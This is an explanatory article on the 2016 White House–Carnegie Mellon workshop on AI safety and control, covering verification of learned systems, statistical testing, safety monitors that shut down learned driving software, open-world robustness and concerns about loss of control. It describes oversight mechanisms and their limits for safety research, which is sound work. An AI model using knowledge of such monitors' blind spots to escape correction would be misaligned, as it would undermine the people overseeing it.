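# The 2016 White House–Carnegie Mellon workshop on safety and control for artificial intelligence

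## How the workshop came about and who took part

On June 28, 2016, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and Carnegie Mellon University held a public workshop in Pittsburgh on safety and control for artificial intelligence. Seventeen speakers from universities, companies and the federal government discussed how to make AI systems behave acceptably outside the laboratory, and how people can keep those systems working as intended and correct or stop them when they don't. The university had held a technical workshop the day before to prepare for the public one. In October 2016, after this workshop and four other public events, the National Science and Technology Council published *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the federal government's survey of AI policy.

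The other events in the series dealt mostly with law, social benefit and the economy. This one dealt with the technical question of how engineers can make AI safe, which interested researchers who worry about AI slipping out of human control. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on that long-term problem, mentioned in a July newsletter, MIRI (2016), that it had attended. When the October 2016 report came out, MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) linked to the workshop's videos and called the result "very promising". One attendee's notes suggest that most participants did not share MIRI's worry.

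### The White House series

Congress created OSTP in 1976. It advises the president on science and technology, and its director also manages the National Science and Technology Council, through which federal departments coordinate their research policy. In May 2016 the council added a Subcommittee on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence. Its members came from 20 departments and agencies, including the Central Intelligence Agency and the Social Security Administration, and from seven offices of the president's staff. The subcommittee's job was to coordinate between agencies, give technical and policy advice, and watch for milestones in AI inside and outside government. Ed Felten, deputy US chief technology officer at OSTP, co-chaired it with a representative of the Commerce Department.

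Felten announced both the subcommittee and a series of workshops on May 3, 2016. Robohub's *White House launches public workshops on AI issues* (2016) reproduces most of the announcement. Felten wrote that the AI of the day was confined to narrow tasks and was nothing like general human intelligence, but that AI systems "can also behave in surprising ways" and people increasingly relied on them to advise decisions and run machinery. Four public workshops would contribute to a public report later that year. In *White House Wants to Discuss the Pros and Cons of Artificial Intelligence*, Darrow (2016) took the series as proof that AI had become a prominent topic.

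Felten announced the workshops, spoke on both days in Pittsburgh and helped lead the subcommittee that later wrote the October 2016 report. According to the attendee's notes, Felten had come up with the idea for the safety workshop the year before.

Sources disagree about how many workshops there were. In Carnegie Mellon's press release of June 22, Spice (2016), in *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*, called the Pittsburgh event the third of four. The October 2016 report has five, with Pittsburgh fourth by date and under a different name. Setting the list that Inside Privacy (2016) published the day after the announcement beside the official list from October clears this up:

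| Date (2016) | City | Title as first announced | Title in the October 2016 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 24 | Seattle | Legal and Governance Implications of Artificial Intelligence | AI, Law, and Governance |
| June 7 | Washington, DC | Artificial Intelligence for Social Good | AI for Social Good |
| June 23 | Palo Alto | (not on the list) | Future of AI: Emerging Topics and Societal Benefit |
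| June 28 | Pittsburgh | Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence | AI Technology, Safety, and Control |
| July 7 | New York | Social and Economic Implications of AI Technologies in the Near-Term | Social and Economic Impacts of AI |

The extra event is the one in Palo Alto, which OSTP held with Stanford University at the Global Entrepreneurship Summit. It took place the day after Carnegie Mellon's release, so the university was still using the count from May. By September 6, Felten and Lyons (2016) were writing on the White House site of "five events". MIRI still used the older count in late October, when it referred to the June workshop and "three other workshops". The date, city and co-host given for "AI Technology, Safety, and Control" show that it is the Pittsburgh workshop.

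Alongside the events, OSTP put out a public request for information in June on the same topics. It closed on July 22 with 161 responses, which OSTP published on September 6. The collected file, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Request for Information on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), opens with a submission from the company Skymind on three of the workshop subjects (law and governance, public good, and social and economic effects) and one other. The request also listed safety and control, the topic MIRI pointed out to its readers. According to the attendee's notes, Felten also publicised the request at the Pittsburgh meeting, a little over three weeks before it closed.

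### The organisers' premise

The organisers' case for safety was mainly about the adoption of AI rather than averting disaster. On the event's web page, Carnegie Mellon University's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they wrote that AI had become practical in vehicles, logistics, military systems, health care and finance, and that many technical leaders now saw confidence in the safety of these systems as the main limit on their use. They added that some experts thought the ability to assure safety and control mattered more to the future of AI than better algorithms.

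They named none of these leaders or experts and cited no evidence. The claim also varied in strength, from "some AI experts" on the web page to "many AI practitioners" in the pre-event invitation on CPS-VO (2016), an online network for researchers on computer-controlled physical systems. The claim is best read as a working assumption that justified the meeting.

The organisers gave the example of a self-driving car going through a highway construction zone on a rainy night. Temporary signs contradict the map, workers stand where pedestrians normally wouldn't, and rain and darkness degrade the car's sensor data. The difficulty comes from the complexity of both the system and its interactions with people and its surroundings. In the press release, Spice made the example harder by supposing that the car must also get a human driver's attention and hand over control. The organisers then added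 two complications. A system that keeps learning changes its own behaviour, so earlier evidence of its safety may no longer hold. It may also meet separately built systems that are learning and adapting too.

William Scherlis, who organised the workshop, directed the Institute for Software Research in Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science. (The Software Engineering Institute, also at Carnegie Mellon, is a separate body and has no listed role in the press release or programme.) Scherlis argued in the release that AI engineering was still at a formative stage, which left "a window of opportunity" to build safety into its ordinary practice. The aim was to do this without giving up much functionality or capacity to learn, and if possible to make AI engineers more productive. To pursue this optimistic aim, the organisers wanted three groups to work together: AI researchers, people who put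 AI to use, and the "assurance community", specialists in producing evidence that software and machines are safe.

### The two programmes

Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016), the index to the workshop's videos, lists the programme for both days. Felten and Scherlis opened the public workshop on June 28, and four sessions followed, each ending in a discussion.

| Session, June 28 | Speakers |
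|---|---|
| AI applications, safety requirements, big ideas | Manuela Veloso (Carnegie Mellon), John Launchbury (Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, DARPA), Jason Matheny (Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, IARPA), Andy Grotto (White House National Security Council) |
| AI algorithms, intrinsic safety, explanations, evaluations | Claire Tomlin (University of California, Berkeley), Tom Dietterich (Oregon State University), Emma Brunskill (Carnegie Mellon), Michael Littman (Brown University) |
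| Mathematical models and reasoning | Jeannette Wing (Microsoft), Kathleen Fisher (Tufts University), Anupam Datta (Carnegie Mellon), Sarah Loos (Google) |
| Systems and safety engineering | Mike Wagner (Carnegie Mellon), Drew Bagnell (Uber), Reid Simmons (National Science Foundation), Brian Murray (ZF, a maker of car parts), Doug Schmidt (Vanderbilt University) |

Nine of the 17 came from universities (four of them from Carnegie Mellon), four from companies and four from the federal government. The invitation on CPS-VO listed only 14 names. Matheny, Grotto and Simmons, who all represented federal bodies, were added later. The speakers included Dietterich, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, and Wing, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research. Littman had been giving press interviews on the risks and benefits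 of AI for more than a year (Polhemus, 2016, *Littman Is An Invited Speaker For The White House's Workshop*).

The preparatory day, June 27, had a different programme and a different sponsor.

| Session, June 27 | Speakers |
|---|---|
| Context | Bill Scherlis (Carnegie Mellon), Ed Felten (OSTP), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft) |
| Perspective | Andrew Moore (Carnegie Mellon), Richard Mallah (Future of Life Institute), Tom Mitchell (Carnegie Mellon) |
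| Focus | Dario Amodei (Google Brain), Claire Le Goues (Carnegie Mellon), Robert Rahmer (IARPA) |

Carnegie Mellon ran this day, with its Science of Security Lablet, a research group on computer security, as co-sponsor. The Lablet's funders provided "modest funding", according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SoS Quarterly Summary Report* (July 2016). There were nine invited speakers, and the university also asked for white papers and offered their writers short speaking slots. According to the October 2016 report, the co-hosts organised side meetings of this kind at all five workshops, and government staff attended them.

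The attendee's notes wrongly describe the two days as one conference sponsored by the White House. Horvitz, Moore, Mallah and Amodei gave the talks that bear most directly on loss of control and flawed objectives on June 27, at a university workshop where Felten, a White House official, also spoke. None of the four was on the programme of the public workshop. Their ideas may well have reached it, since the university planned to present the first day's results there and, according to the Lablet's July report, those results informed the discussion.

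Some of the speakers remained involved in AI safety. By September 2022 Fisher was directing DARPA's Information Innovation Office, the post Launchbury had held in 2016, according to the programme of a workshop on safe AI (NSF, 2022). Tomlin took part in another workshop in February 2025, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), and Dietterich was a senior adviser to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

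About 130 people attended on June 27, by the Lablet's count. According to the attendee's notes, 70 to 100 people were present at any given time over the two days. These figures are compatible because people came and went, and some attended only one day. There is no separate headcount for June 28; the October 2016 report gives only a total of more than 2,000 in-person attendees across the whole series. The audience was almost entirely American, according to the attendee's notes, and included academics, students, contractors, military staff, officials from agencies such as NASA, and a few researchers on long-term control.

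### The surviving record

The speakers and their sessions are well documented. The video index, the Lablet's July report, and slides dated February 16, 2017 on the site of SoS-VO (2017), a network for security researchers, all have the same names, but all three probably go back to one list at Carnegie Mellon.

The written sources give little detail about what the speakers said. The video index has no titles or abstracts. Microsoft Research's *Reflections on Safety and Artificial Intelligence* gives the title of the Microsoft talk on June 27 but no abstract. The speaker was presumably Horvitz, the only person from Microsoft on that day's programme. The SoS-VO slides reproduce a few slides from Wagner's and Moore's talks, but Moore's refer the reader to accompanying notes for their substance.

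Carnegie Mellon also promised to publish its own report on the workshop in late summer 2016, but searches did not find one. The October edition of Carnegie Mellon University's *SoS Quarterly Summary Report* (2016) repeats the July edition's paragraph on the workshop and does not mention a report.

That leaves the attendee's notes as the main written account of the talks, but they are selective. The attendee cared about the long-term control of AI, picked out the points that bore on it, and warned readers that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) came up less often than this selection makes it seem. By the attendee's own description, most of the talks concerned the reliability of systems already in use or close to it. The notes also contain small errors, such as a garbled name for Amodei's employer, and the attendee could not always explain recorded phrases when readers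 asked about them.

The notes also cover the two days unevenly. They describe individual talks by seven of the nine speakers on the preparatory day but name only six of the 17 at the public workshop. They cover Launchbury, Matheny, Grotto and Dietterich at some length and give Wing and Loos a sentence each. They name nobody from the session on systems and safety engineering, which was the closest of the four to the organisers' premise. Apart from the recordings, Wagner's few slides are the main record of what that session's speakers presented.

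## Verification and validation of systems that learn

Engineers who must show that a machine is safe divide the work into verification, which checks that the system meets its stated requirements, and validation, which checks that those requirements are correct and complete. Suppose a specification requires train doors to open within two seconds of a button press but doesn't require them to stay shut while the train is moving. Doors that open in time pass verification, but the specification fails validation because it is incomplete. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence from both verification and validation, that the system is safe enough for a given use, such as one railway line at a limited speed.

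By 2016, verification had become powerful for some ordinary software. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) cites seL4, the core of an operating system, which researchers had checked mathematically against a formal specification. Such a proof assumes a fixed, known machine, but robots and cars work in surroundings that their designers only partly know, which is one reason designers turn to machine learning.

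### Wagner's pedestrian

Mike Wagner, who spoke in the session on systems and safety engineering, used a requirement that looks simple: "The car shall [stop] for [pedestrians] [in a crosswalk]." The slides on the SoS-VO site include it without explaining the brackets, but each pair encloses a term that people, unlike computers, understand without a definition.

Stopping requires rules for how far short of the crosswalk to halt, how hard the car may brake with a truck close behind, and when it may move off again. If learned software predicts where people will walk, whether the car needs to stop also depends on that prediction. Pedestrians include people in wheelchairs and workers carrying a sheet of plywood, and probably don't include the life-size figure on a bus advertisement. Someone pushing a bicycle might or might not count. "In a crosswalk" might mean both feet on the paint or one foot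 off the kerb, and the paint may be worn away or under snow.

An engineer developing ordinary software would have to settle these questions in writing. With machine learning, the engineer collects labelled photographs instead, and the training process finds a statistical rule that fits them. Koopman and Wagner (2016) concluded in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation* that the training data therefore become the de facto requirements.

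Validation, as the aviation software standard DO-178C defines it, is hard to do when training data takes the place of written requirements. Wagner's slides quote the standard's definition, which is to determine that the requirements are correct "and that they are complete". Reviewers can read a list of written requirements and argue about what is missing, but they can't do that with tens of thousands of photographs, and nothing alerts them if the collection has hardly any wheelchairs in it. They also can't assume that the model will treat a wheelchair user much like a person on foot. Koopman and Wagner warned that what people see as almost the same does not reliably predict how a learned model responds. Their slides reproduce a well-known demonstration in which a network recognises a car or a bus but fails on a copy that looks identical unless the difference is magnified.

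Verification is also harder for systems that learn. An inspector normally traces each requirement to the part of the program that carries it out and to the test that checks it. A trained network has no line of code that defines a pedestrian, so an inspector cannot trace a requirement about pedestrians to the code in this way.

Wagner's slides then use a scheme of argument from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, in which an arguer moves from data to a conclusion using a warrant, a general rule that permits the step. In Wagner's version the conclusion appears to be "A pedestrian is present". For a learned detector, the data are the camera's pixels, and the warrant is roughly that an image shows a pedestrian when the network gives it a high score.

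The inference from the network's score to what is on the street is hard to justify. Physics justifies reading a temperature off a thermometer. The case for trusting the network is that it gave the right answers on a set of test images and that the street the car is on resembles them, but nobody can confirm that resemblance by reading the network's weights. A safety case for the car must also justify inferring from a low score that a crosswalk is empty, and a mistake in that inference is more likely to kill someone than a mistake about a high score.

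### Random testing and proof

According to the attendee's notes, Andrew Moore, Carnegie Mellon's dean of computer science, said on the preparatory day that verification would be difficult because the possible behaviours of an AI system multiply quickly. He discussed two methods, stochastic testing and theorem proving. Stochastic testing means running the system in randomly chosen situations and counting failures.

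A short calculation shows how much a clean record is worth. Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. A failure rate is implausible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, if it would give such a clean run less than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ < 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) < ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the implausible rates are those above about 3/n. After n trials without a failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/n.

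Showing that a failure rate is under one in a million therefore takes about 3 million trials without a failure, and showing that it is under one in 10 million takes about 30 million. If one trial fails, the first number rises to about 4.7 million. The figures of one in a million and one in 10 million both appear on a slide headed "The Commitment" from Moore's talk, though the slide doesn't show what they measure.

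Koopman and Wagner applied the same reasoning to New York's taxis. The fleet of 13,437 cabs drove about 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes in 2015 that killed or seriously injured someone, or one per 134 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars were at least as safe, a company would have to drive them about 401 million miles without one such crash, a distance the entire taxi fleet covers in five months. For 99% confidence, the distance is 617 million miles.

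They called these distances optimistic because the calculation assumes that failures are independent and that the test miles are representative. Three million failure-free trials on dry roads bound the failure rate there but give almost no information about the organisers' rainy construction zone. The count also stops being valid if the car keeps learning. The organisers had raised this complication, and Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon discussed it on the preparatory day, according to the attendee's notes.

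Theorem proving is part of formal methods, which *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes as the rigorous mathematical specification, design and verification of systems. A proof covers every case that its assumptions allow, including cases too rare to turn up in testing. Moore added that trying to prove a system safe often uncovers unsafe edge cases, so the attempt can be useful even when the proof fails.

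Sarah Loos of Google said that proving an AI system safe can take enormous amounts of computation, according to the attendee's notes, which have only one sentence on her talk. Each yes-or-no condition (is it raining, is the light green, is there a cyclist on the left) doubles the number of combinations to check, so thirty conditions give 2³⁰, or 1,073,741,824. A computer that checked a thousand combinations a second would need about 12 days. With ten more conditions it would need about 35 years. Practical provers instead reason about whole groups of cases at once, such as every speed between 20 and 30 miles an hour, though there can be many groups too.

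For Wagner's car, the need to define "pedestrian" as a formula is probably a greater obstacle to formal proof than cost. Testing doesn't require such a formula, because a person can look at the result and see that the car failed to stop for a pedestrian.

Koopman and Wagner proposed reducing how much had to be proved. In their design, the learned software drives, and a separate monitor, written as ordinary software, shuts the learned software down if it goes outside safe limits. The design assigns all the safety requirements to the monitor, which engineers can check with existing methods. Because a car in traffic can't simply switch off, a basic backup system must then bring it to a halt, which takes only seconds. They reported good results with monitors, including one that shut down an unmanned vehicle for going too fast. They accepted that certifying the learned algorithms themselves remained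 a significant challenge.

The speed limit is easy to monitor because a speedometer reading shows whether the vehicle has broken it. A monitor that enforced Wagner's sentence would have to detect pedestrians, and would probably need its own learned detector to do so.

### Testing for a list of bad outcomes

Moore favoured testing, at least for the time being. According to the National Science and Technology Council, he argued that AI algorithms were so opaque that the most effective way to reduce unintended outcomes was to make a long list of bad outcomes and build specialised tests for each. The council says he made this argument at the public workshop, but his talk was on the preparatory day.

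The council's example is a photo-captioning model that labelled some close-up photos of dark-skinned people "gorilla". Its developers had tested it and found it accurate on a high percentage of all photos. A model can make such errors and still have high overall accuracy. If a test set of 100,000 photos included 200 such close-ups and the model gave ten of them that caption, those errors would lower its overall accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point. They would also count the same as labelling ten spaniels as retrievers, because neither the model nor the metric accounts for race or its history.

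Testing from a list deals with both problems. Testers would deliberately collect pictures of faces and have the captions checked by people who could recognise an unacceptable one. The 3/n rule would then apply to portraits alone. If 3,000 suitable portraits produced no offensive captions, testers could put the rate for portraits of that kind below about one in 1,000, regardless of how the model captions other pictures.

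A list is limited to what somebody has imagined. The test for this caption is easy to write now, and it would probably have caught the error. The case is notorious because the team didn't think of the test beforehand. Lists grow after each accident, so they protect better against a repeat than against a first occurrence.

Testers can rely less on their own imagination if a machine generates the test inputs. Koopman and Wagner described a project at Carnegie Mellon that fed robots random mixtures of valid and invalid inputs. It found systems that failed when the clock jumped backwards, when data were stale, or when a sensor value was not a number, and it commonly exposed defects that extensive field testing had missed. A program can detect a crashed robot automatically, but no program in 2016 could have flagged the gorilla caption as offensive unless someone had first told it what to look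 for. According to the attendee's notes, Tom Dietterich, who spoke about situations outside a system's model, conceded that creative searches for flaws find many problems but don't verify that the system is safe.

### Explanation, auditability and the influence of inputs

A pedestrian detector might pass every test because it has learned to look for the painted stripes of a crosswalk. It would then miss a person crossing anywhere else. Tests on crosswalks can't reveal this flaw, but an explanation of the detector's decisions could. Such an explanation would directly help in assessing Toulmin's warrant, the reasoning that connects evidence to a claim.

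According to the attendee's notes on the public workshop, John Launchbury of DARPA sorted AI capabilities into describing, predicting and explaining, in order of increasing difficulty. Launchbury said explaining would need transparent decision-making and probabilistic programming, in which programmers write models that represent uncertainty explicitly. In the same notes, Jason Matheny of IARPA listed verification, validation, security and control as requirements for AI systems, and wanted "auditability" as a weaker form of explainability.

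The notes don't define auditability, but presumably it means that an outsider can reconstruct what the system did, even if nobody can say why. For the car, an audit log would show the camera frame, the detector's score and when the brakes came on. Investigators could use it to find which component failed, but not to tell whether the detector had relied on the legs or the stripes.

Anupam Datta of Carnegie Mellon spoke at the public workshop too. The attendee's notes don't mention the talk, but a paper from the same year sets out a way to measure what a system relies on, and the council's October report cites it as an example of black-box testing, in which the tester chooses the inputs and watches the outputs. Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, define the influence of an input i as

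ι(i) = Q(X) − Q(X₋ᵢUᵢ)

Here Q is whatever quantity the analyst cares about, such as the share of women a hiring program approves. X is the applicants' real data, and X₋ᵢUᵢ is the same data with only input i replaced by an independent random draw from the values that occur in the population.

Their example is a moving company whose hiring program has inputs that include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights. Men in the example lift more on average, so gender and hiring are correlated whichever of the two inputs the program uses. The program approves 20% of women. When the analyst replaces each woman's gender with a random value, the share stays at 20%, so the influence of gender is 0.20 − 0.20 = 0. When the analyst randomises lifting ability instead, women's hiring goes up by 20%. If that means 20 percentage points, the share rises to 40% and the influence is 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20. (If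 it means a fifth more women, the share is 24% and the influence is −0.04.) The negative value means that women's real lifting scores lowered their approval rate. The program uses lifting ability and does not use gender, which could matter in court because an employer may be able to defend a strength test as a business necessity.

Changing inputs one at a time can miss much of their influence. If a program approves only people who are both old and rich, changing only the age or only the income of someone young and poor doesn't alter the result, so both inputs score zero. In a standard set of income records, Datta and colleagues found that for more than half of the 19,537 people they examined, no single input had any influence on the result.

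Their remedy is to randomise sets of inputs together and divide the joint effect using the Shapley value, a formula from game theory that averages what each input adds over every order in which the analyst could randomise them. If half the population is old, half is rich, and the two traits are independent, randomising both gives the young, poor applicant a one-in-four chance of approval. Each input gets half of that effect, or one in eight.

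The method needs few samples compared with the number of trials needed to support a safety claim. By the paper's formula, about 18,400 samples are enough to estimate an influence to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. The method works best where each input is meaningful by itself, as age and income are. A single pixel isn't, so an analyst of the pedestrian detector would first have to decide which groups of pixels to treat as one input. Random draws can also produce unrealistic combinations, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience, and the program's answers about them may be of little interest. The result describes what the program uses, but whether the program should use it is again a matter for validation.

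### What engineers can verify in 2026

Launchbury returned to the problem the following year in a talk to specialists in high-confidence software. In the abstract of *Keynote Presentation* (2017), Launchbury noted the irony that detailed mathematical verification was finally coming within reach for traditional systems software just as demand spread to very different systems. Launchbury's example was face recognition, where it isn't clear how even to state a correctness property. People can understand the requirement "the program names the right person", but nobody can write it as a condition on pixels. Wagner's brackets raise the same difficulty, and more computing power does not remove it.

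The problem remained in February 2025, when Tomlin and Michael Littman, who had both spoken in Pittsburgh, attended a workshop on safe AI at the University of Pennsylvania. According to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, formal verification has serious trouble scaling and often can't handle properties that depend on meaning, because these typically have no analytical form. Testing gives no formal guarantee, and testers lack good measures of how much their tests cover. Statistical methods can miss rare events and depend on assumptions about the inputs that may not hold. Monitors that watch a system in operation usually have no independent source of correct answers to check it against.

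Participants also wanted a model to count as unsafe if it predicts correctly for the wrong reasons. By that definition, a detector that relies on stripes would be unsafe even if it made no errors in testing.

Engineers can prove some narrower properties of a network, most commonly local robustness. A network is locally robust at an image x if it gives the same answer for every image whose pixels all differ from those of x by at most a small number ε. A proof of this rules out the trick with the car and the bus, but only for that x and ε, and it does not show that the answer is correct. The workshop report makes a related criticism of computer vision research, which often studies small mathematical disturbances, while the practical ones come from rain, fog and people altering the scene.

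Even these narrower proofs are hard to get. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) calls neural network verification an open problem "despite significant efforts over the last years". It lists 13 competing tools. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for proving the property or finding a counterexample, earns nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

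The winner, α,β-CROWN, uses the same grouping that lets provers avoid the explosion Loos described. It calculates upper and lower limits on the network's output for a whole region of inputs at once. If the limits rule out a violation, the proof is finished. If they are too loose to rule one out, the tool splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again, and the number of cases can grow very quickly.

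*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) identifies the current challenges in verifying neural networks as scale and the limited range of properties that people can express. The competition made some progress on the second challenge in 2026 with a new specification language that lets users state properties involving several networks or nonlinear arithmetic.

Many tools' proofs assume that the network calculates with exact real numbers, but the computer running it rounds them. An input very close to the boundary can therefore violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. For 2026 the organisers fixed a reference version of the software and checked every counterexample against it. Ladner and colleagues concede that results in borderline cases may still depend on the numerical details of how the network runs.

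## Robustness, objectives and the dispute over loss of control

According to the attendee's notes, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Tom Dietterich both distinguished errors within an AI system's model of the world from events the model leaves out. A self-driving car whose model includes rain may still underestimate how much rain lengthens its stopping distance. If the model omits mattresses falling off trucks, the car has no estimate of them. In a 2016 address, published as *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2017) called what a model represents as uncertain "known unknowns" and what it omits "unknown unknowns". Dietterich (2024) recalled in *AI in Open Worlds* that Horvitz had addressed the same society on AI in the open world in 2008.

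### The closed world and the open world

AI does well in closed worlds because they have a set number of variables, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*. A laboratory test is usually a closed world. If researchers train a classifier on ten kinds of object and test it on new examples of the same ten, one of its labels is always right. Such a classifier typically divides all its confidence among the ten labels, so outside the laboratory it must give an eleventh kind of object one of those labels.

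Dietterich's group at Oregon State University met this problem when it built a system to identify insects. Scientists judge the health of streams by counting the insects in them, which is slow work for experts, so the group trained a vision system to recognise 54 groups of stoneflies, caddisflies and mayflies. The system was accurate on test images. But a net dragged through a stream also picks up leaves, twigs and other bugs, and the system had to assign each of them to one of the 54 groups.

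The obvious fix is to reject any image on which the system has low confidence. When Dietterich tried this, with the threshold set to make the two error rates equal, the system rejected more than 20% of known insects and accepted more than 20% of leaves and other unfamiliar objects as known insects. A separate anomaly detector, which screens each input before it reaches the classifier, did better in an experiment with letters of the alphabet. Even so, it had to reject half of the familiar letters to miss fewer than 5% of the unfamiliar ones. Rejecting familiar objects that often would make a self-driving car impractical, because it would keep stopping.

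### Errors within a model

Designers can plan for errors within a model because they can calculate how much harm an error of a given size would do. According to the attendee's notes, Horvitz discussed optimising with uncertain parameters on the preparatory day. One such method in Dietterich's address is conditional value at risk, which scores a plan by the average of its worst outcomes.

Suppose a fast route saves ten minutes on nine trips out of ten and nothing on the tenth, while a slow route saves seven minutes every time. The fast route saves more on average, nine minutes against seven. But a planner that compares the routes only on their worst tenth of trips picks the slow route, because it still saves seven minutes on those trips and the fast route saves none.

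This caution also protects against wrong probabilities. Dietterich cites a proof that the plan with the best average over the worst fraction α of outcomes is also the best plan against an imaginary opponent who can multiply the probability of any course of events by up to 1/α. If α is one tenth, the opponent can raise the chance of a bad trip on the fast route from 10% to 100%, and the route's average falls to zero. But the opponent can't raise a probability of zero, so if the model leaves out falling mattresses, the cautious plan gives no protection against them.

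### Wider models and redundant ones

The most direct remedy for an omission is to add what is missing. Dietterich thought that existing systems failed mainly because they had "a model of almost nothing", but a complete model is impossible. A car will start if it has fuel, a charged battery and working parts, and also if nobody has put a potato in the tailpipe, and the list never ends. Wider models also need more data, by a rule of thumb in the address:

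error rate ∝ model complexity / training data size

A model ten times as complex needs ten times the data to keep the same error rate. Each addition may also introduce a mistake that spreads through the system's reasoning. Search companies can find and remove such mistakes because people make millions of queries a day, but in a self-driving car the mistakes would show up in traffic, where they could cause a crash.

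Horvitz and Dietterich also suggested running several models in parallel. Horvitz wanted engineers to look into any problem that appeared in even one of them. Dietterich's address gives the example of SATzilla, a program that chooses among solvers for logic puzzles. It tries two solvers for a few seconds, measures properties of the puzzle, and gives the remaining time to whichever of seven solvers looks most suitable. It solved 92% of a set of 1,490 puzzles within 20 minutes each, while the best single solver in the comparison solved 80%.

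Combining pedestrian detectors can't be expected to bring the same gain as combining solvers. A solver can check whether it has found a solution, but Dietterich notes that groups of learned models have no such check. If one detector finds a pedestrian and another doesn't, neither can check its answer.

Models that run in parallel may also fail together. Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of pedestrians, and the car brakes if either one finds somebody. If their errors are independent, both miss 1% × 1%, or 0.01%, of pedestrians. If half of each detector's misses are people the other also misses, both miss 0.5%. Adding the second detector then cuts the number of missed pedestrians by half, instead of by 99%. More detectors won't bring the rate below 0.5% if fog hides the same people from all of them.

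Testers can measure how often two detectors fail together. If both detectors never miss the same pedestrian in a test with 600 pedestrians, the 3/n rule puts the joint miss rate below 0.5%. With 30,000 pedestrians, the rule puts it below 0.01%. These bounds hold only for conditions like those tested, so a clean record in sunshine doesn't show whether the detectors would fail together in fog.

Dietterich proposed making failures less alike by describing a concept in several independent ways, which the attendee's notes call "knowledge-level redundancy". The address uses an example from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. An arch can be described as two upright blocks with a third across the top, or as something that makes a child change hands when pushing a toy car through it. An oddly shaped arch may not fit the first description but still fit the second. To detect people, a real car might use one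 detector for human outlines and another for body heat, since darkness hides an outline but not warmth. According to the attendee's notes, Dietterich said that this approach would take wider experience and more data.

In a later reply to a reader, the attendee remembered the idea as checking that an object fits all its definitions before being certain what it is. A car would have to apply that check to the claim that the crosswalk is empty, and brake if any detector reported a pedestrian. This would cause more false alarms. If two detectors each reported a nonexistent pedestrian 1% of the time, and their errors were independent, the car would stop unnecessarily almost 2% of the time.

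### Dietterich's view in 2025

At the workshop, Dietterich also recommended creative searches for flaws. By 2025, a program could do much of the searching. *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* (Dietterich, 2025) describes AdvSim, which starts from a recording of real traffic and changes how one or more other vehicles accelerate and steer. It simulates what the self-driving car's laser sensor would pick up, runs the driving software, and keeps whichever change causes the most trouble. These changes increased collisions by 376%. After being retrained on both the original data and the new cases, the software still collided in 17.7% of cases.

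AdvSim deliberately picks bad situations, so that figure isn't the risk on a real road. To estimate real risk, engineers can give each simulated situation s the weight P(s)/Q(s), where P is its probability in normal operation and Q is its probability in the simulation. If the simulation produces a dangerous lane change 100 times as often as real traffic does, a crash that follows counts as a hundredth of a crash. In Dietterich's example of a runway detector, 57.2% of the deliberately chosen samples fell where the detector failed, compared with 0.6% of random ones. The weighted estimate of the failure rate was 0.58%, close to the random result. Targeted simulation can reduce the very large number of trials that random testing needs, but any event missing from P still gets zero weight.

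Detectors for unfamiliar inputs had improved too. Dietterich called them mature but warned that no method can guarantee to detect everything new. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on six kinds of image, then gave it four new kinds. Most of the new images stayed near the centre of the network's internal map, away from the known kinds, but others landed among the known kinds, where a detector using that map couldn't tell them apart. Dietterich suggested training on far more varied data, so that the network would already have the features to represent an unfamiliar object such as a one-wheeled electric skateboard.

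The larger change was to make organisations responsible for dealing with surprises. All eight remedies in the 2016 address were technical methods, but Dietterich (2025), in *Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems*, treated safety as a continuing task for the organisations that build, run and regulate a system. They must keep it safe despite disturbances such as budget cuts, staff reductions and strange objects on the road. Since nobody can list the unknown unknowns in advance, these organisations should watch for anomalies and near misses, and be ready to redesign the system at any time.

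Some near misses are hard to notice. If a car must stay two metres from pedestrians and someone jumps out of its way, the car's log will show that it kept the required distance. To recognise the danger, software would have to work out what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still. Dietterich listed this kind of reasoning among the methods that AI still needed.

Dietterich said on the closing slide of that talk that general-purpose AI is harder still. Engineers can divide a self-driving truck's defined domain, such as freeways, into scenarios and examine them for hazards, but a general-purpose model has no such domain except in narrow applications. He added that the technology changes very often and that the organisations and rules for keeping it safe are poorly developed.

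### The cleaning robot

A system that recognises everything around it can still do harm if it has the wrong objective. Dario Amodei spoke about this on the preparatory day, mostly summarising a paper from the same month, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), according to the attendee's notes. The paper describes five research problems using an imaginary office-cleaning robot that learns by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward.

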